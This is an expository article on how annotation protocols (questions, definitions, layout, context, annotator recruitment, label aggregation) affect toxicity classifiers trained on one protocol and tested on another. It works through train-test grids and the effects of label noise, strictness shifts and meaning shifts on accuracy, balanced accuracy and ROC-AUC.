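# Training toxicity classifiers on one annotation protocol and testing them on another

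## What is being tested, and how is the test set up?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely people are to find a piece of text, usually an online comment, toxic. Websites use these classifiers to hide comments or send doubtful ones to a moderator, and researchers use them to measure abuse in large collections of text. "Toxic" covers insults, threats, hate speech and other abuse. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) adopts a common definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to drive people out of the discussion. The best-known classifier is Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on millions of comments from online publishers. Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

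Developers build a toxicity classifier by collecting texts, paying people called annotators to label each one, and fitting a statistical model that imitates the labels. Many annotators are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. To test the model, the developers run it on labelled texts they held back from training and count how often its answers match the annotators'. Because developers use human labels for both training and testing, a collection method that skews the labels affects both, and the skew will not show up in the usual score.

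### What an annotation protocol fixes

An annotation protocol is everything that determines how a text is labeled: the question, the definitions, the task layout, the context shown, the annotators, and the rule for combining their answers.

The question put to annotators can concern their own feelings or an outside standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked one group "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and another "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Protocols also differ in the answers annotators can choose from. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, describe one dataset with a yes-or-no label for hate speech and another with three options: hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neither. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like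 trainer, like bot?*, ran an early train-test experiment on Wikipedia comments rated on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution".

The definitions given to annotators settle cases that the question leaves open. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) told annotators that hate speech expresses hatred towards a group or aims to demean its members. They added that a tweet that repeats a slur to protest against it is offensive language but not hate speech. Without that sentence, some annotators would presumably have labelled such tweets hate speech because they contain a slur.

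Layout is how the task is arranged on the screen. One version of Kern and colleagues' task offered the options "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on a single screen. Other versions asked about hate speech and offensive language on separate screens.

Context can change how an annotator reads a comment. In an example from Pavlopoulos and colleagues, "Great argument!" replies to a comment containing the words "you're inherently stupid". The reply looks harmless on its own, but an annotator who sees both comments may well read it as sarcasm. For most datasets of the time, annotators did not see the earlier comment.

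Recruitment rarely produces an even mix of annotators. Binns and colleagues found that 55.6% of the workers who labelled the Wikipedia comments were men and 28.6% were women. The rest were in neither group or gave no answer.

The rule for combining annotators' answers is the least visible choice. HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts, has three labels per post, and the standard practice is to keep the majority label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts, so majority voting discards at least one person's answer for nearly half of them. A developer can instead train on the proportion of votes for each label, so that two votes for hateful and one for offensive become 0.67 and 0.33, or model each annotator separately. Kern and colleagues gave the classifier all three labels of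 each tweet without combining them.

In practice, datasets differ in several of these choices at once. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three native speakers of the language independently labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, using Twitter's hateful conduct policy as the definition. The researchers added four texts with known answers to every batch of 2,500 to catch inattentive workers. Someone who compares this dataset with HateXplain therefore cannot attribute a difference to any single choice.

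### The question behind the test

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement, much as survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire. In the simplest version of their model, the label that annotator *i* gives to text *j* on occasion *t* is a sum:

label = μ(*j*) + β(*j*) + ρ(*i*) + σ(*i*, *j*, *t*)

Here μ is the text's true label, β is the error caused by the text's difficulty, ρ is the annotator's consistent tendency, and σ is the effect of temporary factors such as tiredness. For subjective matters like hate speech, Chew and colleagues also allow the true label to differ between annotators.

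A protocol can affect all three error terms. Hiding the earlier comment makes some texts harder to judge, recruitment determines whose tendencies affect the labels, and a long task tires annotators. If a protocol shifts all its annotators' labels in the same direction on the same texts, the shift can't be detected from the dataset alone, because the annotators still agree with one another. A model trained on those labels can't separate the shift from the true label. The shift can be detected only when other people label the same texts under another protocol.

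The question is whether a classifier trained on labels collected another way would behave differently, and whose labels would reveal the difference. Evaluation normally assumes one "ground truth", a single set of correct answers. Binns and colleagues proposed using several sets, each representing a different norm of offence, and comparing a classifier's errors across them. Kern and colleagues later named the wider phenomenon "annotation sensitivity", meaning the effect of the collection method on the labels and on the models trained on them.

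*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models as annotators, distinguishes four properties: validity (whether the label captures the intended concept), performance (whether it matches a benchmark), reliability (whether the same procedure gives the same result again) and sensitivity (whether the result survives a different but equally defensible procedure). Training a classifier on one protocol and testing it on another concerns sensitivity. This is a narrower question than whether the classifier is good, and the test cannot show which protocol labels toxicity correctly.

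### Building the grid

The results go into a train-test grid, a table of scores with one row for each training protocol and one column for each test protocol. Cells on the diagonal are matched, meaning that the classifier was trained and tested on labels from the same protocol. All other cells are unmatched. Kern and colleagues' experiment, which varied only the layout of the task, is a good model for every step of building the grid.

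**Annotators label the same texts under every protocol.** If the texts differ, a difference in the labels may reflect the texts rather than the protocol. Kern and colleagues took 3,000 tweets and collected three labels for each tweet under each of five layouts, which left 44,900 labels after two annotators' corrupted work was lost. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had to use different texts for their larger dataset, in which annotators judged 10,000 comments without context and 10,000 other comments with it. They could compare the overall rates of toxicity, but they could not count how many comments changed label. They had to do this because recruiting two strictly separate groups of annotators for the same comments had left them with only 19 and 23 people on their crowdsourcing platform, and the work went too slowly.

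**Annotators are assigned to protocols at random.** Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to the five layouts and kept each person in one layout throughout. Without random assignment, stricter people might happen to end up under one protocol, and their strictness would look like an effect of the layout. Keeping each person in one layout also prevents carry-over, because an annotator who has seen a comment with its context cannot later judge it as if the context were unknown. Random assignment is impossible when the comparison is between different kinds of annotators. Binns and colleagues compared labels from men with labels from women, so any other differences between the men and women on that platform could also have affected the results.

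**The data are split into training and test sets by tweet, so all labels of a tweet fall in the same set.** Kern and colleagues trained on 2,250 tweets and tested on the other 750, using the same split for every protocol. With three labels per tweet, each protocol has 6,750 training labels and 2,250 test labels. If the labels were split instead, one label of a tweet could land in the training data and another in the test data, and a classifier could score well by memorising the tweet. This would inflate scores most when the classifier is trained and tested on the same protocol, because it would have memorised a label from that protocol. The split also has to be the same for every protocol, because otherwise a classifier trained on one protocol would be tested on tweets it was trained on when it is tested on another.

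**Each protocol gets its own classifier, with identical settings.** Kern and colleagues used BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and trained it further on the labels from each layout. They kept the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data the same for every layout, so a difference between rows has to come from the labels or from chance. Pavlopoulos and colleagues did not hold the settings equal in their comparison. They scored Perspective, whose training labels came from annotators who saw no context, against labels given with context. It reached a ROC-AUC (explained below) of 0.79, while a BERT model trained on labels given with context reached 0.73. Perspective had far more training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of context.

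The studies also differ in their choice of development set, the labelled data that developers use to decide which version of a model to keep. Kern and colleagues took it from the training data of the same layout, so each classifier saw labels from only one protocol before the final test. Pavlopoulos and colleagues took it from the comments labelled in context, even for classifiers trained on labels without context, so those classifiers were selected using the same kind of labels they were later tested on.

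**Researchers repeat the training several times.** A neural network starts from partly random values set by a number called the seed, so the same labels can yield a slightly better or worse classifier with a different seed. Kern and colleagues trained with ten seeds and averaged the results. With five annotation layouts and two targets, hate speech and offensive language, that makes a hundred BERT classifiers. Binns and colleagues instead repeated the sampling of ratings. For each comment, they drew ten ratings at random from men, from women or from a balanced mix, and averaged them. They built ten training sets of each kind and trained a simple word-counting classifier on each set. Their repetitions show how much the results depend on which individuals did the labelling, while repeating with different seeds shows only the effect of randomness in training.

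Kern and colleagues tested each classifier on the labels from all five annotation layouts. This gives 25 combinations of training and test layout, five matched and twenty unmatched. The test tweets are the same throughout, and only the labels change. No classifier could score perfectly, because the test used each annotator's individual label. A classifier gives one answer per tweet, so when the three annotators split two to one, at least one of their labels counts against it. The more often annotators split under a test layout, the lower the highest possible score on its labels.

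### The measures

Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor guide when toxic comments are rare. In Pavlopoulos and colleagues' larger dataset, only 1.5% of the comments judged in context were toxic, so a classifier that never flags anything would be right 98.5% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of positives found and the share of negatives found, where "positive" means toxic, hateful or offensive, depending on what the classifier is looking for. If ten of 100 comments are toxic, a classifier that flags nothing finds 0% of the positives and 100% of the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing. A classifier that finds six of the ten toxic comments and correctly passes 81 of the other 90 gets (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75, even though its plain accuracy is 87%, lower than the 90% of the classifier that flags nothing. *TRIAGE*,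 a 2026 review of measures for medical AI, recommends balanced accuracy for the same reason.

Balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off, the score above which the classifier's answer counts as "toxic", but ROC-AUC does not. ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative; 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means one no better than chance. Suppose three toxic comments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The toxic comment scores higher in five of the six possible toxic-harmless pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The balanced accuracy is 0.58 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.67 with a cut-off of 0.8, although the ranking is the same. A grid in one measure can therefore look different from a grid in the other, so it is worth having both.

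Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between sets of labels. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label ten comments and differ on two. If they agree that four are toxic and four are harmless, their twenty labels divide evenly, and two labels drawn at random from the twenty would differ 53% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.62. If they instead agree on eight harmless comments and no toxic ones, raw agreement is still 80%, but only two of the twenty labels are "toxic". Two labels drawn at random would then differ only 19% of the time, and alpha drops to about −0.06.

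Alpha is separate from the scores in the grid. Binns and colleagues used it to measure agreement among annotators within a group. Kern and colleagues used it to compare the most frequent label each tweet received under different layouts, and to compare the predictions of classifiers trained on different layouts. The second comparison matters because two classifiers can earn the same score while making different mistakes, and the grid alone would not show that difference.

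### Reading a small grid

Here is an invented grid for two protocols, A and B, with scores in balanced accuracy.

| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Mean of row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on A** | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| **Trained on B** | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| **Mean of column** | 0.835 | 0.785 | |

Both classifiers score lower on B's labels than on A's. The classifier trained on A scores 0.84 on A's labels and 0.78 on B's. The classifier trained on B, in the row below, scores four points lower on B's labels than on A's, even though B's labels come from its own protocol. A developer who had only the first classifier might wrongly attribute its six-point drop to the mismatch between protocols.

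A row effect means that one training protocol produces better classifiers than the other, regardless of the test labels. Both rows average 0.81, so there is no row effect here. A column effect means that one protocol's test labels are easier to predict, regardless of the training labels. A's labels are easier by 0.835 − 0.785 = 0.05, which accounts for most of the six-point drop.

The third quantity is the diagonal advantage, the mean of the matched cells minus the mean of the unmatched cells. The matched cells average (0.84 + 0.79) / 2 = 0.815 and the unmatched cells average (0.78 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.805, so the advantage is 0.01. Only this quantity measures the effect of matching. Each score can be written as the sum of an overall level, a row effect, a column effect and, for matched cells only, a bonus *d*. In a complete grid, all rows and columns appear equally often among the matched cells,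 and likewise among the unmatched cells. Subtracting the two means therefore cancels the level and the row and column effects, leaving only *d*. If a cell is missing, they no longer cancel exactly.

Reading down a column is often more useful for someone with a fixed purpose. A platform that wants its classifier to agree with protocol B would compare 0.79 with 0.78 and conclude that collecting its training labels under B gains one point. Whether that gain is more than chance depends on the number of test texts and on how large a gap appears between identical protocols. Real grids may look different from this one, though in Kern and colleagues' grids for the five layouts, scores also differed across rows and columns and were no higher on the diagonal.

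### Grids with missing parts

Many experiments fill only part of the table, most often by testing on only one protocol's labels. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained classifiers on labels given with and without context but tested them all on labels given with context, which they assumed to be more reliable. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some annotators whether a text or image had certain features, such as obscene language, and others whether it broke a rule against those features. They trained one set of models on each kind of label and tested both sets only on the judgements about rules.

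A single column cannot separate a row effect from a diagonal advantage. If column A is deleted from the invented grid, the remaining scores are 0.78 for the classifier trained on A and 0.79 for the one trained on B. In the full grid, this one-point difference came from the match between training and test protocols. But if the classifier trained on B had scored 0.85 on A's labels instead of 0.83, the diagonal advantage would be zero, and the difference would mean that B's labels were better training material by one point. Column B would look the same in both cases. A single column also leaves the column effect unknown, since there is no second set of test labels to compare with.

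This is not a problem if everyone accepts the test labels as the target. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to judge violations should agree with people who judge violations, and for that purpose their column shows which labels to train on. It does not show why the other labels do worse. They might be worse for predicting any target, or they might be good for predicting a different one.

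In other experiments, the test labels come from none of the training protocols, so every cell is unmatched. Binns and colleagues describe this setup for a developer who can divide the training data by the annotators' views but must test on labels from the website where the classifier will run. The scores show which training labels come closest to the website's standard, which may be all the developer needs. They do not show whether the highest-scoring protocol resembles the website's, whether it produces better classifiers in general, or how much better a classifier trained on the website's own labels would have been.

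Kern and colleagues' combined test set, which pools the labels from all five layouts, is a milder case. For each classifier, about a fifth of the test labels come from the layout it was trained on, so the comparison between rows is fair. But pooling hides how scores differ between test layouts (the columns) and how each classifier scores on its own layout (the diagonal).

The most limited design tests only one combination of training and test protocols, and the two don't match. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) tested Perspective on comments whose annotators had seen the preceding comment. Perspective's error grew as the researchers narrowed the test to comments whose ratings depended more on that context. They thought this was probably because Perspective was trained on labels from people who had seen no context. They had no classifier trained on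 labels given in context for comparison, so although their explanation may be right, these comments could also be hard for any classifier, whatever labels it learned from.

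## What results should we expect if labels differ in noise, strictness or meaning?

Labels from two protocols can differ in three ways. One protocol may produce more random errors (noise). Annotators under the two protocols may rank texts in the same order but set different thresholds for "toxic", which is a strictness shift. Or they may rank the texts differently because they are judging different things, which is a difference in meaning. Kern and colleagues left open whether their own layout effects were noise or "concept drift", a change in what the classifier is supposed to predict. They wrote that the effects are noise if every text has one true label, and concept drift if all the layouts are equally valid.

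Some simple algebra shows what each kind of difference would do to a train-test grid, and where two kinds would look the same.

### What a mismatch costs in accuracy

Let p_j(x) be the chance that protocol *j* labels text *x* toxic. If one annotator labels each text, p_j(x) is 0.6 when six in ten of the protocol's annotators would always call the text toxic and the rest never would. It is also 0.6 when every annotator would call the text toxic six times out of ten. If the protocol combines several answers, p_j(x) is the chance that the combined label is "toxic".

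In *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, Cai and Wei (2019) study posterior drift, which here means that two groups of annotators label the same kinds of texts but differ in p, the probability that a given text is labeled toxic. One of their examples is crowdsourcing, where a developer has many labels from ordinary workers and a few from experts. With ample data and a flexible model, a classifier trained for accuracy labels a text toxic whenever p under its training protocol exceeds 1/2, because predicting the more common label maximizes accuracy.

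Now suppose researchers train a classifier on protocol *k* and test it on protocol *j*'s labels. For text *x*, the answer "toxic" is right with chance p_j(x) and the answer "harmless" is right with chance 1 − p_j(x). The two chances differ by |2p_j(x) − 1|. The classifier trained on *j* always gives the answer with the better chance. The classifier trained on *k* loses nothing where it gives the same answer, and loses |2p_j(x) − 1| where it gives the other one. So:

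accuracy lost in column *j* = average of |2p_j(x) − 1| over all texts, counting zero where the two classifiers agree

Cai and Wei give this formula for the gap between any classifier and the best possible one, but their printed version has an equals sign where there should be a "not equal" sign. *Minimax convergence rates of a binary plug-in type classification procedure* (2026) gives it correctly. Neither work deals with annotation protocols. The application to train-test grids and all the worked examples below are not from any published source.

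Take two protocols, A and B, that agree about most texts:

| Texts | Share of all texts | p under A | p under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clearly toxic | 40% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Contested | 10% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Both classifiers match 95% of the labels on the uncontested texts, which adds 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the accuracy in every cell. On the contested texts, the classifier trained on A predicts "harmless" and the one trained on B predicts "toxic". Each matches 60% of its own protocol's labels on these texts and 40% of the other's. The matched cells therefore score 0.855 + 0.06 = 0.915 and the unmatched cells score 0.855 + 0.04 = 0.895. The formula gives the same difference, 0.1 × |2 × 0.4 − 1| = 0.02.

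If the contested texts have p = 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B, the matched cells score 0.945 and the unmatched cells 0.865, so the loss grows to 0.08. The matched scores also rise, because annotators within each protocol agree more about these texts.

For two protocols, the diagonal advantage is the average of |p_A(x) − p_B(x)| over all texts, again counting zero where the classifiers agree. Wherever they disagree, p is above 1/2 under one protocol and below it under the other, so the losses in the two columns add up to 2|p_A(x) − p_B(x)|, and the diagonal advantage is half that sum. With more than two protocols, the diagonal advantage is the mean of the two-protocol values over all pairs.

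The diagonal advantage in accuracy therefore cannot be negative if the training data are ample, but it can easily be zero even when the labels differ. Suppose the contested texts have p = 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B. Annotators under B call these texts toxic four times as often, but both classifiers still label them harmless. Accuracy is then 0.945 in column A and 0.915 in column B for both rows, so the diagonal advantage is zero.

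Cai and Wei consider this the natural assumption for crowdsourcing. Workers differ in accuracy, but if each group is right more than half the time, p falls on the same side of 1/2 for both groups. Several other theoretical studies make the same assumption, according to *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025), which deals with the case where the best decision rule changes. The assumption is doubtful for toxicity, since a different question or a different group of annotators could well move p to the other side of 1/2 for some texts.

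The size of a diagonal advantage is ambiguous. An advantage of 0.01 could mean that the two protocols give opposite labels, with certainty, to 1% of the texts, or that the probability of a toxic label moves from 0.45 to 0.55 on 10% of them. A moderator would care much more about the first case.

### Noise lowers columns

Suppose two protocols ask for the same judgement, but a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random because annotators misread a comment or clicked the wrong button. A classifier matches a test label when it is right and the label is correct, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too. So:

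measured accuracy = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × true accuracy

A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.86 when 5% of the test labels are wrong, and 0.74 when 20% are. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives the rule behind these figures in terms of error rates and shows that it holds for any classifier. Someone who knew the share of wrong test labels could calculate the true accuracy from the measured one.

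Random errors in the training labels, by contrast, do not change which label is more likely, as long as the error rate *e* is below 1/2. They move p to *e* + (1 − 2*e*)p, which is closer to 1/2 but on the same side of it. With 20% errors, a text with p = 0.6 goes to 0.56, so "toxic" is still the more likely label. The best classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the best for the clean ones, a property that Scott (2018) calls immunity in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*. With ample data, noise in the training labels does not change a classifier's scores. If protocol A has 5% errors and protocol B has 20%, both classifiers score 0.86 in column A and 0.74 in column B, and the diagonal advantage is zero.

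Noise also shrinks the differences within a column. Two classifiers with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85 score 0.74 and 0.71 on labels with 20% errors, so a five-point difference becomes three. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that the order stays the same, at least on average. A real diagonal advantage shrinks in the same way. The 0.08 in the example above would fall to 0.048 if a fifth of the labels under both protocols were wrong at random, and a small test could miss it.

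A protocol can be noisier simply because of how it combines answers. If each annotator errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is wrong only 10.4% of the time. The classifier that scores 0.74 on individual labels would score 0.82 on majority labels, even though the same annotators answered the same question.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that the most accurate classifier stays the same even if label errors are far more common on some texts than others, provided that each text's error rate is below one half and does not depend on whether its correct label is toxic or non-toxic. They also considered errors that are most common on borderline texts, which they think is a reasonable model of human annotation. Under some further conditions, such errors leave the best ranking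 of the texts unchanged, so they should not create a diagonal advantage in ROC-AUC either.

The grid cannot separate real disagreement among annotators from noise. If one protocol uses a more varied group of annotators, p will be closer to 1/2 on many texts, and that protocol's column will score lower, just as it would if the annotators had been careless.

How much noise lowers balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC also depends on how common toxic texts are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. Then 5 toxic comments are labelled harmless and 45 harmless ones are labelled toxic, so nearly a third of the 140 comments labelled toxic are harmless. According to a formula in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026), if the best possible ROC-AUC on clean labels is 0.90, these errors lower it to 0.77. If half the comments were toxic,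 the same error rate would lower it only to 0.86. The figures for balanced accuracy are the same. Two protocols with the same error rate can therefore have different scores in their columns simply because one has a smaller share of toxic texts.

The errors in the example also raised the positive rate from 10% to 14%, although the annotators' threshold for calling a text toxic didn't change. When toxic texts are rare, random errors mislabel more harmless texts as toxic than toxic texts as harmless, so a higher positive rate may be a sign of careless labeling.

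### A strictness shift moves the cut-off

Annotation errors often run mostly in one direction. Suppose hurried annotators miss 30% of the toxic comments but never flag a harmless one. Then p, the probability that a comment is labeled toxic, falls to 0.7p, and a classifier trained on these labels predicts "toxic" only where the original p was above 0.71. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) makes the general point that a classifier that is optimal for labels with mostly one-directional errors is usually not optimal for clean labels. In a grid of results across protocols, missed toxic comments look the same as a stricter standard for calling a comment toxic.

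Scott's definition covers both. One protocol's p is a strictly increasing function of the other's, so a text that is more likely to count as toxic under one is also more likely to count as toxic under the other. Here is an invented example:

| Texts | Share of all texts | p under strict protocol | p under lenient protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Rude | 20% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
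| Abusive | 20% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The classifier trained on strict labels flags only the abusive texts, while the one trained on lenient labels also flags the rude ones. When tested on strict labels, the strict-trained classifier scores 0.91 and the lenient-trained one 0.79. When tested on lenient labels, the lenient-trained classifier scores 0.87 and the strict-trained one 0.79. The diagonal advantage, which is the average gain from training and testing on the same kind of labels, is therefore 0.10. This is a large effect, and it comes entirely from the rude texts.

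ROC-AUC doesn't show any of this. Both classifiers rank abusive texts above rude ones and rude ones above harmless ones, so they have the same ROC-AUC within each column. It happens to be 0.89 in all four cells. Ushio and colleagues prove more generally that any score that rises with p has the best possible ROC-AUC, whatever its scale.

Resetting the cut-off recovers the lost performance. The classifier trained on lenient labels gives rude texts a score of about 0.70 and abusive ones about 0.95. If a developer raises its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8, it stops flagging rude texts and reaches 0.91 on strict labels, the same as the matched classifier. When a classifier trained on strict labels is tested on lenient ones, the developer instead lowers the cut-off to between 0.05 and 0.20.

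Choosing the new cut-off normally requires some labels from the target protocol, but far fewer than training a new classifier. Scott points out that some uses need no target labels. If a platform's moderators can review only 2% of comments, the best policy is to send them the 2% with the highest scores. Finding that 2% requires only unlabelled comments from the platform, and a strictness shift doesn't change which comments the moderators see.

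A strictness shift may still lower ROC-AUC somewhat, because a very strict protocol may not distinguish between mild cases at all. Suppose annotators under the strict protocol flag rude texts no more often than harmless ones, at p = 0.05. A classifier trained on their labels does not learn to rank rude texts above harmless ones, so its ROC-AUC on lenient labels falls from 0.89 to 0.74, and changing the cut-off cannot fix the ranking. The classifier trained on lenient labels does not have this problem on strict labels, because it has learned a finer ranking than they require. A loss in ROC-AUC in only one direction may therefore reflect a difference in strictness rather than meaning.

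### A difference in meaning changes the ranking

Suppose one protocol asks whether a comment contains offensive words and another asks whether it demeans a group. Friends swearing at each other would count as toxic under the first but mostly not under the second, and the reverse would hold for politely worded prejudice. Let each of these two kinds of comment make up 10% of the texts, with p = 0.8 under the protocol that counts it and 0.2 under the other. Another 60% are harmless, with p = 0.05 under both, and the remaining 20% are plainly abusive, with p = 0.9 under both.

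Accuracy is 0.91 in the matched cells and 0.79 in the unmatched cells. This is about the same loss as from the strictness shift, but moving the cut-off recovers only half of it, which brings accuracy on the other protocol's labels to 0.85 at most. A classifier trained to find offensive words ranks the swearing above the polite prejudice, so no cut-off can flag the prejudice without also flagging the swearing.

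The positive rate is 31% under both protocols, so comparing positive rates would reveal nothing.

ROC-AUC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89, because most pairs of a positive and a negative text include a plainly harmless or plainly abusive text that both classifiers rank correctly. A three-point difference in ROC-AUC can therefore accompany a complete reversal on a fifth of the texts. Anyone using ROC-AUC to tell strictness from meaning should check whether a small diagonal advantage is larger than chance before dismissing it. Scoring the contested texts separately would show the reversal much more clearly.

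Correcting for a difference in meaning requires new labels. *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (2021) studies the case where the best classifiers for two sources differ, and assumes that a fairly simple correction links one source's label probabilities to the other's. If that assumption holds, a few labels from the target protocol are enough to learn the correction, and most of the training data can come from the other protocol. In the example, the correction would have to lower the scores of friendly swearing and raise those of polite prejudice. This works only if the model can recognise both kinds of text, and a model trained only to find offensive words may not have learned to recognise polite prejudice.

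### When balanced accuracy favours the unmatched classifier

With ample data, a matched classifier always has the highest accuracy in its column or ties for it. This is not true of balanced accuracy, because 1/2 is usually the wrong cut-off for that measure.

Ushio and colleagues prove that a classifier gets the best possible balanced accuracy by flagging a text whenever p > θ, where p is the text's chance of a positive label and θ is the positive rate of the test labels. Flagging the text adds to the expected share of positives found in proportion to p/θ and reduces the expected share of negatives found in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − θ), and the gain is larger than the loss when p > θ. If only 10% of the labels are positive, a classifier should flag a text that has a 30% chance of a positive label, even though such flags will usually be wrong. A classifier trained for accuracy won't flag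 it, because the label is more likely to be negative. A classifier trained on labels with a lower bar for toxicity might flag it, but because of that lower bar rather than the positive rate of the test labels.

Suppose that 80% of texts are harmless, 10% rude and 10% abusive. Under the strict protocol, p is 0.02, 0.30 and 0.80 for the three groups, and the positive rate is 12.6%. Under the lenient protocol, p is 0.05, 0.60 and 0.90, and the positive rate is 19%. The grid shows balanced accuracy, with plain accuracy in brackets:

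| | Tested on strict | Tested on lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on strict** | 0.806 (0.934) | 0.731 (0.890) |
| **Trained on lenient** | 0.885 (0.894) | 0.864 (0.910) |

When tested on strict labels, the classifier trained on lenient labels scores eight points higher in balanced accuracy than the one trained on strict labels, but four points lower in plain accuracy. It finds 87% of the positives, compared with 63%, but raises more false alarms. Balanced accuracy gives each false alarm less weight than each missed positive because negatives are much more common.

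The classifier trained on lenient labels has higher balanced accuracy on both sets of test labels, by about eleven points on average, while the diagonal advantage is only 0.027. The two classifiers rank the texts identically and differ only in their thresholds, so the eleven-point gap doesn't show that lenient labels are better training material or that their annotators took more care.

The diagonal advantage in balanced accuracy can be negative. Suppose 8% of texts are labeled toxic under the strict protocol and 20% under the lenient one. The two classifiers disagree on 5% of the texts, which only the lenient-trained classifier flags. These texts each have a 0.45 probability of being labeled toxic under the strict protocol and 0.55 under the lenient one. Flagging them adds 12.6 points of balanced accuracy on the strict labels but only 5.5 points on the lenient labels. The diagonal advantage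 is half the difference, or about −3.5 points, even though the protocols set different thresholds for toxicity. A balanced-accuracy grid with no diagonal advantage is therefore weak evidence that the protocols agree.

The choice of cut-off affects how published grids should be read. Kern and colleagues used plain accuracy to choose which version of each classifier to keep, but reported balanced accuracy. Around 30% of their hate speech labels were positive, so the best cut-off for balanced accuracy would have been nearer 0.3 than 0.5, assuming the classifiers' scores were good estimates of p. If researchers choose the best cut-off for every cell, using held-out labels from the test protocol, the matched classifier can no longer score below a mismatched one in the ideal case. Any remaining advantage on the diagonal then comes from how the classifiers rank the texts.

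*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* reports that if each class has a constant error rate, the classifier with the best balanced accuracy on noisy labels also has the best on clean ones. This no longer holds if the error rate varies from text to text. Menon and colleagues showed that only a probability cut-off of 1/2 remains correct under such noise. For any other cut-off, the right decision about a text depends on that text's own error rate, which is unknown.

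### Small training sets turn noise into row effects

All of this assumes ample training data, but real training sets may be small, and noisy labels then make a classifier worse. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a standard result that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the error rate. With 5% errors, a developer needs 1.2 times as many labels as with none, and with 20% errors 2.8 times as many. A set of 6,750 labels is then about as useful as 5,470 clean ones if 5% are wrong, and 2,430 if 20% are. The factor comes from a worst-case bound, so it is only a rough guide for a pretrained model like BERT. Cannings and colleagues found the same factor in the variance of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each text like the most similar texts in the training set.

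Suppose the classifier trained on A's labels, with 5% errors, reaches a true accuracy of 0.90, and the one trained on B's labels, with 20% errors, reaches only 0.86. The noise formula gives this grid:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on A** | 0.860 | 0.740 |
| **Trained on B** | 0.824 | 0.716 |

B now has the lower scores in both its row and its column. The classifier trained on A beats the one trained on B when both are tested on B's labels, this time in plain accuracy. Cai and Wei's theory allows for this, because a label from another source can be more useful than one from the target source if the other source's labels are decisive enough. A platform that wants to predict the judgements of a hurried crowd may do better to train on labels from careful experts, provided both groups mean the same thing by "toxic".

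The diagonal advantage in this grid is 0.006. The difference between rows is 0.036 in column A but only 0.024 in column B, because column B's labels are noisier and noise shrinks the differences within a column. There is therefore always a diagonal advantage when the noisier protocol also produces the worse classifier. It equals the difference in error rates times the difference in true accuracy, here 0.15 × 0.04. This is small, but some of the effects that researchers look for are also small.

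Strictness can also produce a row effect by reducing the number of positive training examples. If a strict protocol labels 1.5% of 10,000 comments as toxic, the classifier has only 150 positive examples. A more lenient protocol would supply more, and the resulting classifier might rank texts better when tested on any protocol's labels.

Training on more data can help identify a row effect due to noise. If noise is the cause, the gap between the rows should shrink as the training set grows, whereas a gap due to strictness should remain until someone changes the cut-off. This check can miss noise, because some models stay inaccurate however much noisy data they are trained on. Cannings and colleagues simulated data in which 10% of cases were positive and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. The best possible error rate was 7.0%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines,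 which can learn flexible boundaries, came close to that rate with enough data. Linear discriminant analysis, a simpler method that assumes each class has a bell-shaped distribution, did not come close even as the training set grew.

### From patterns to causes

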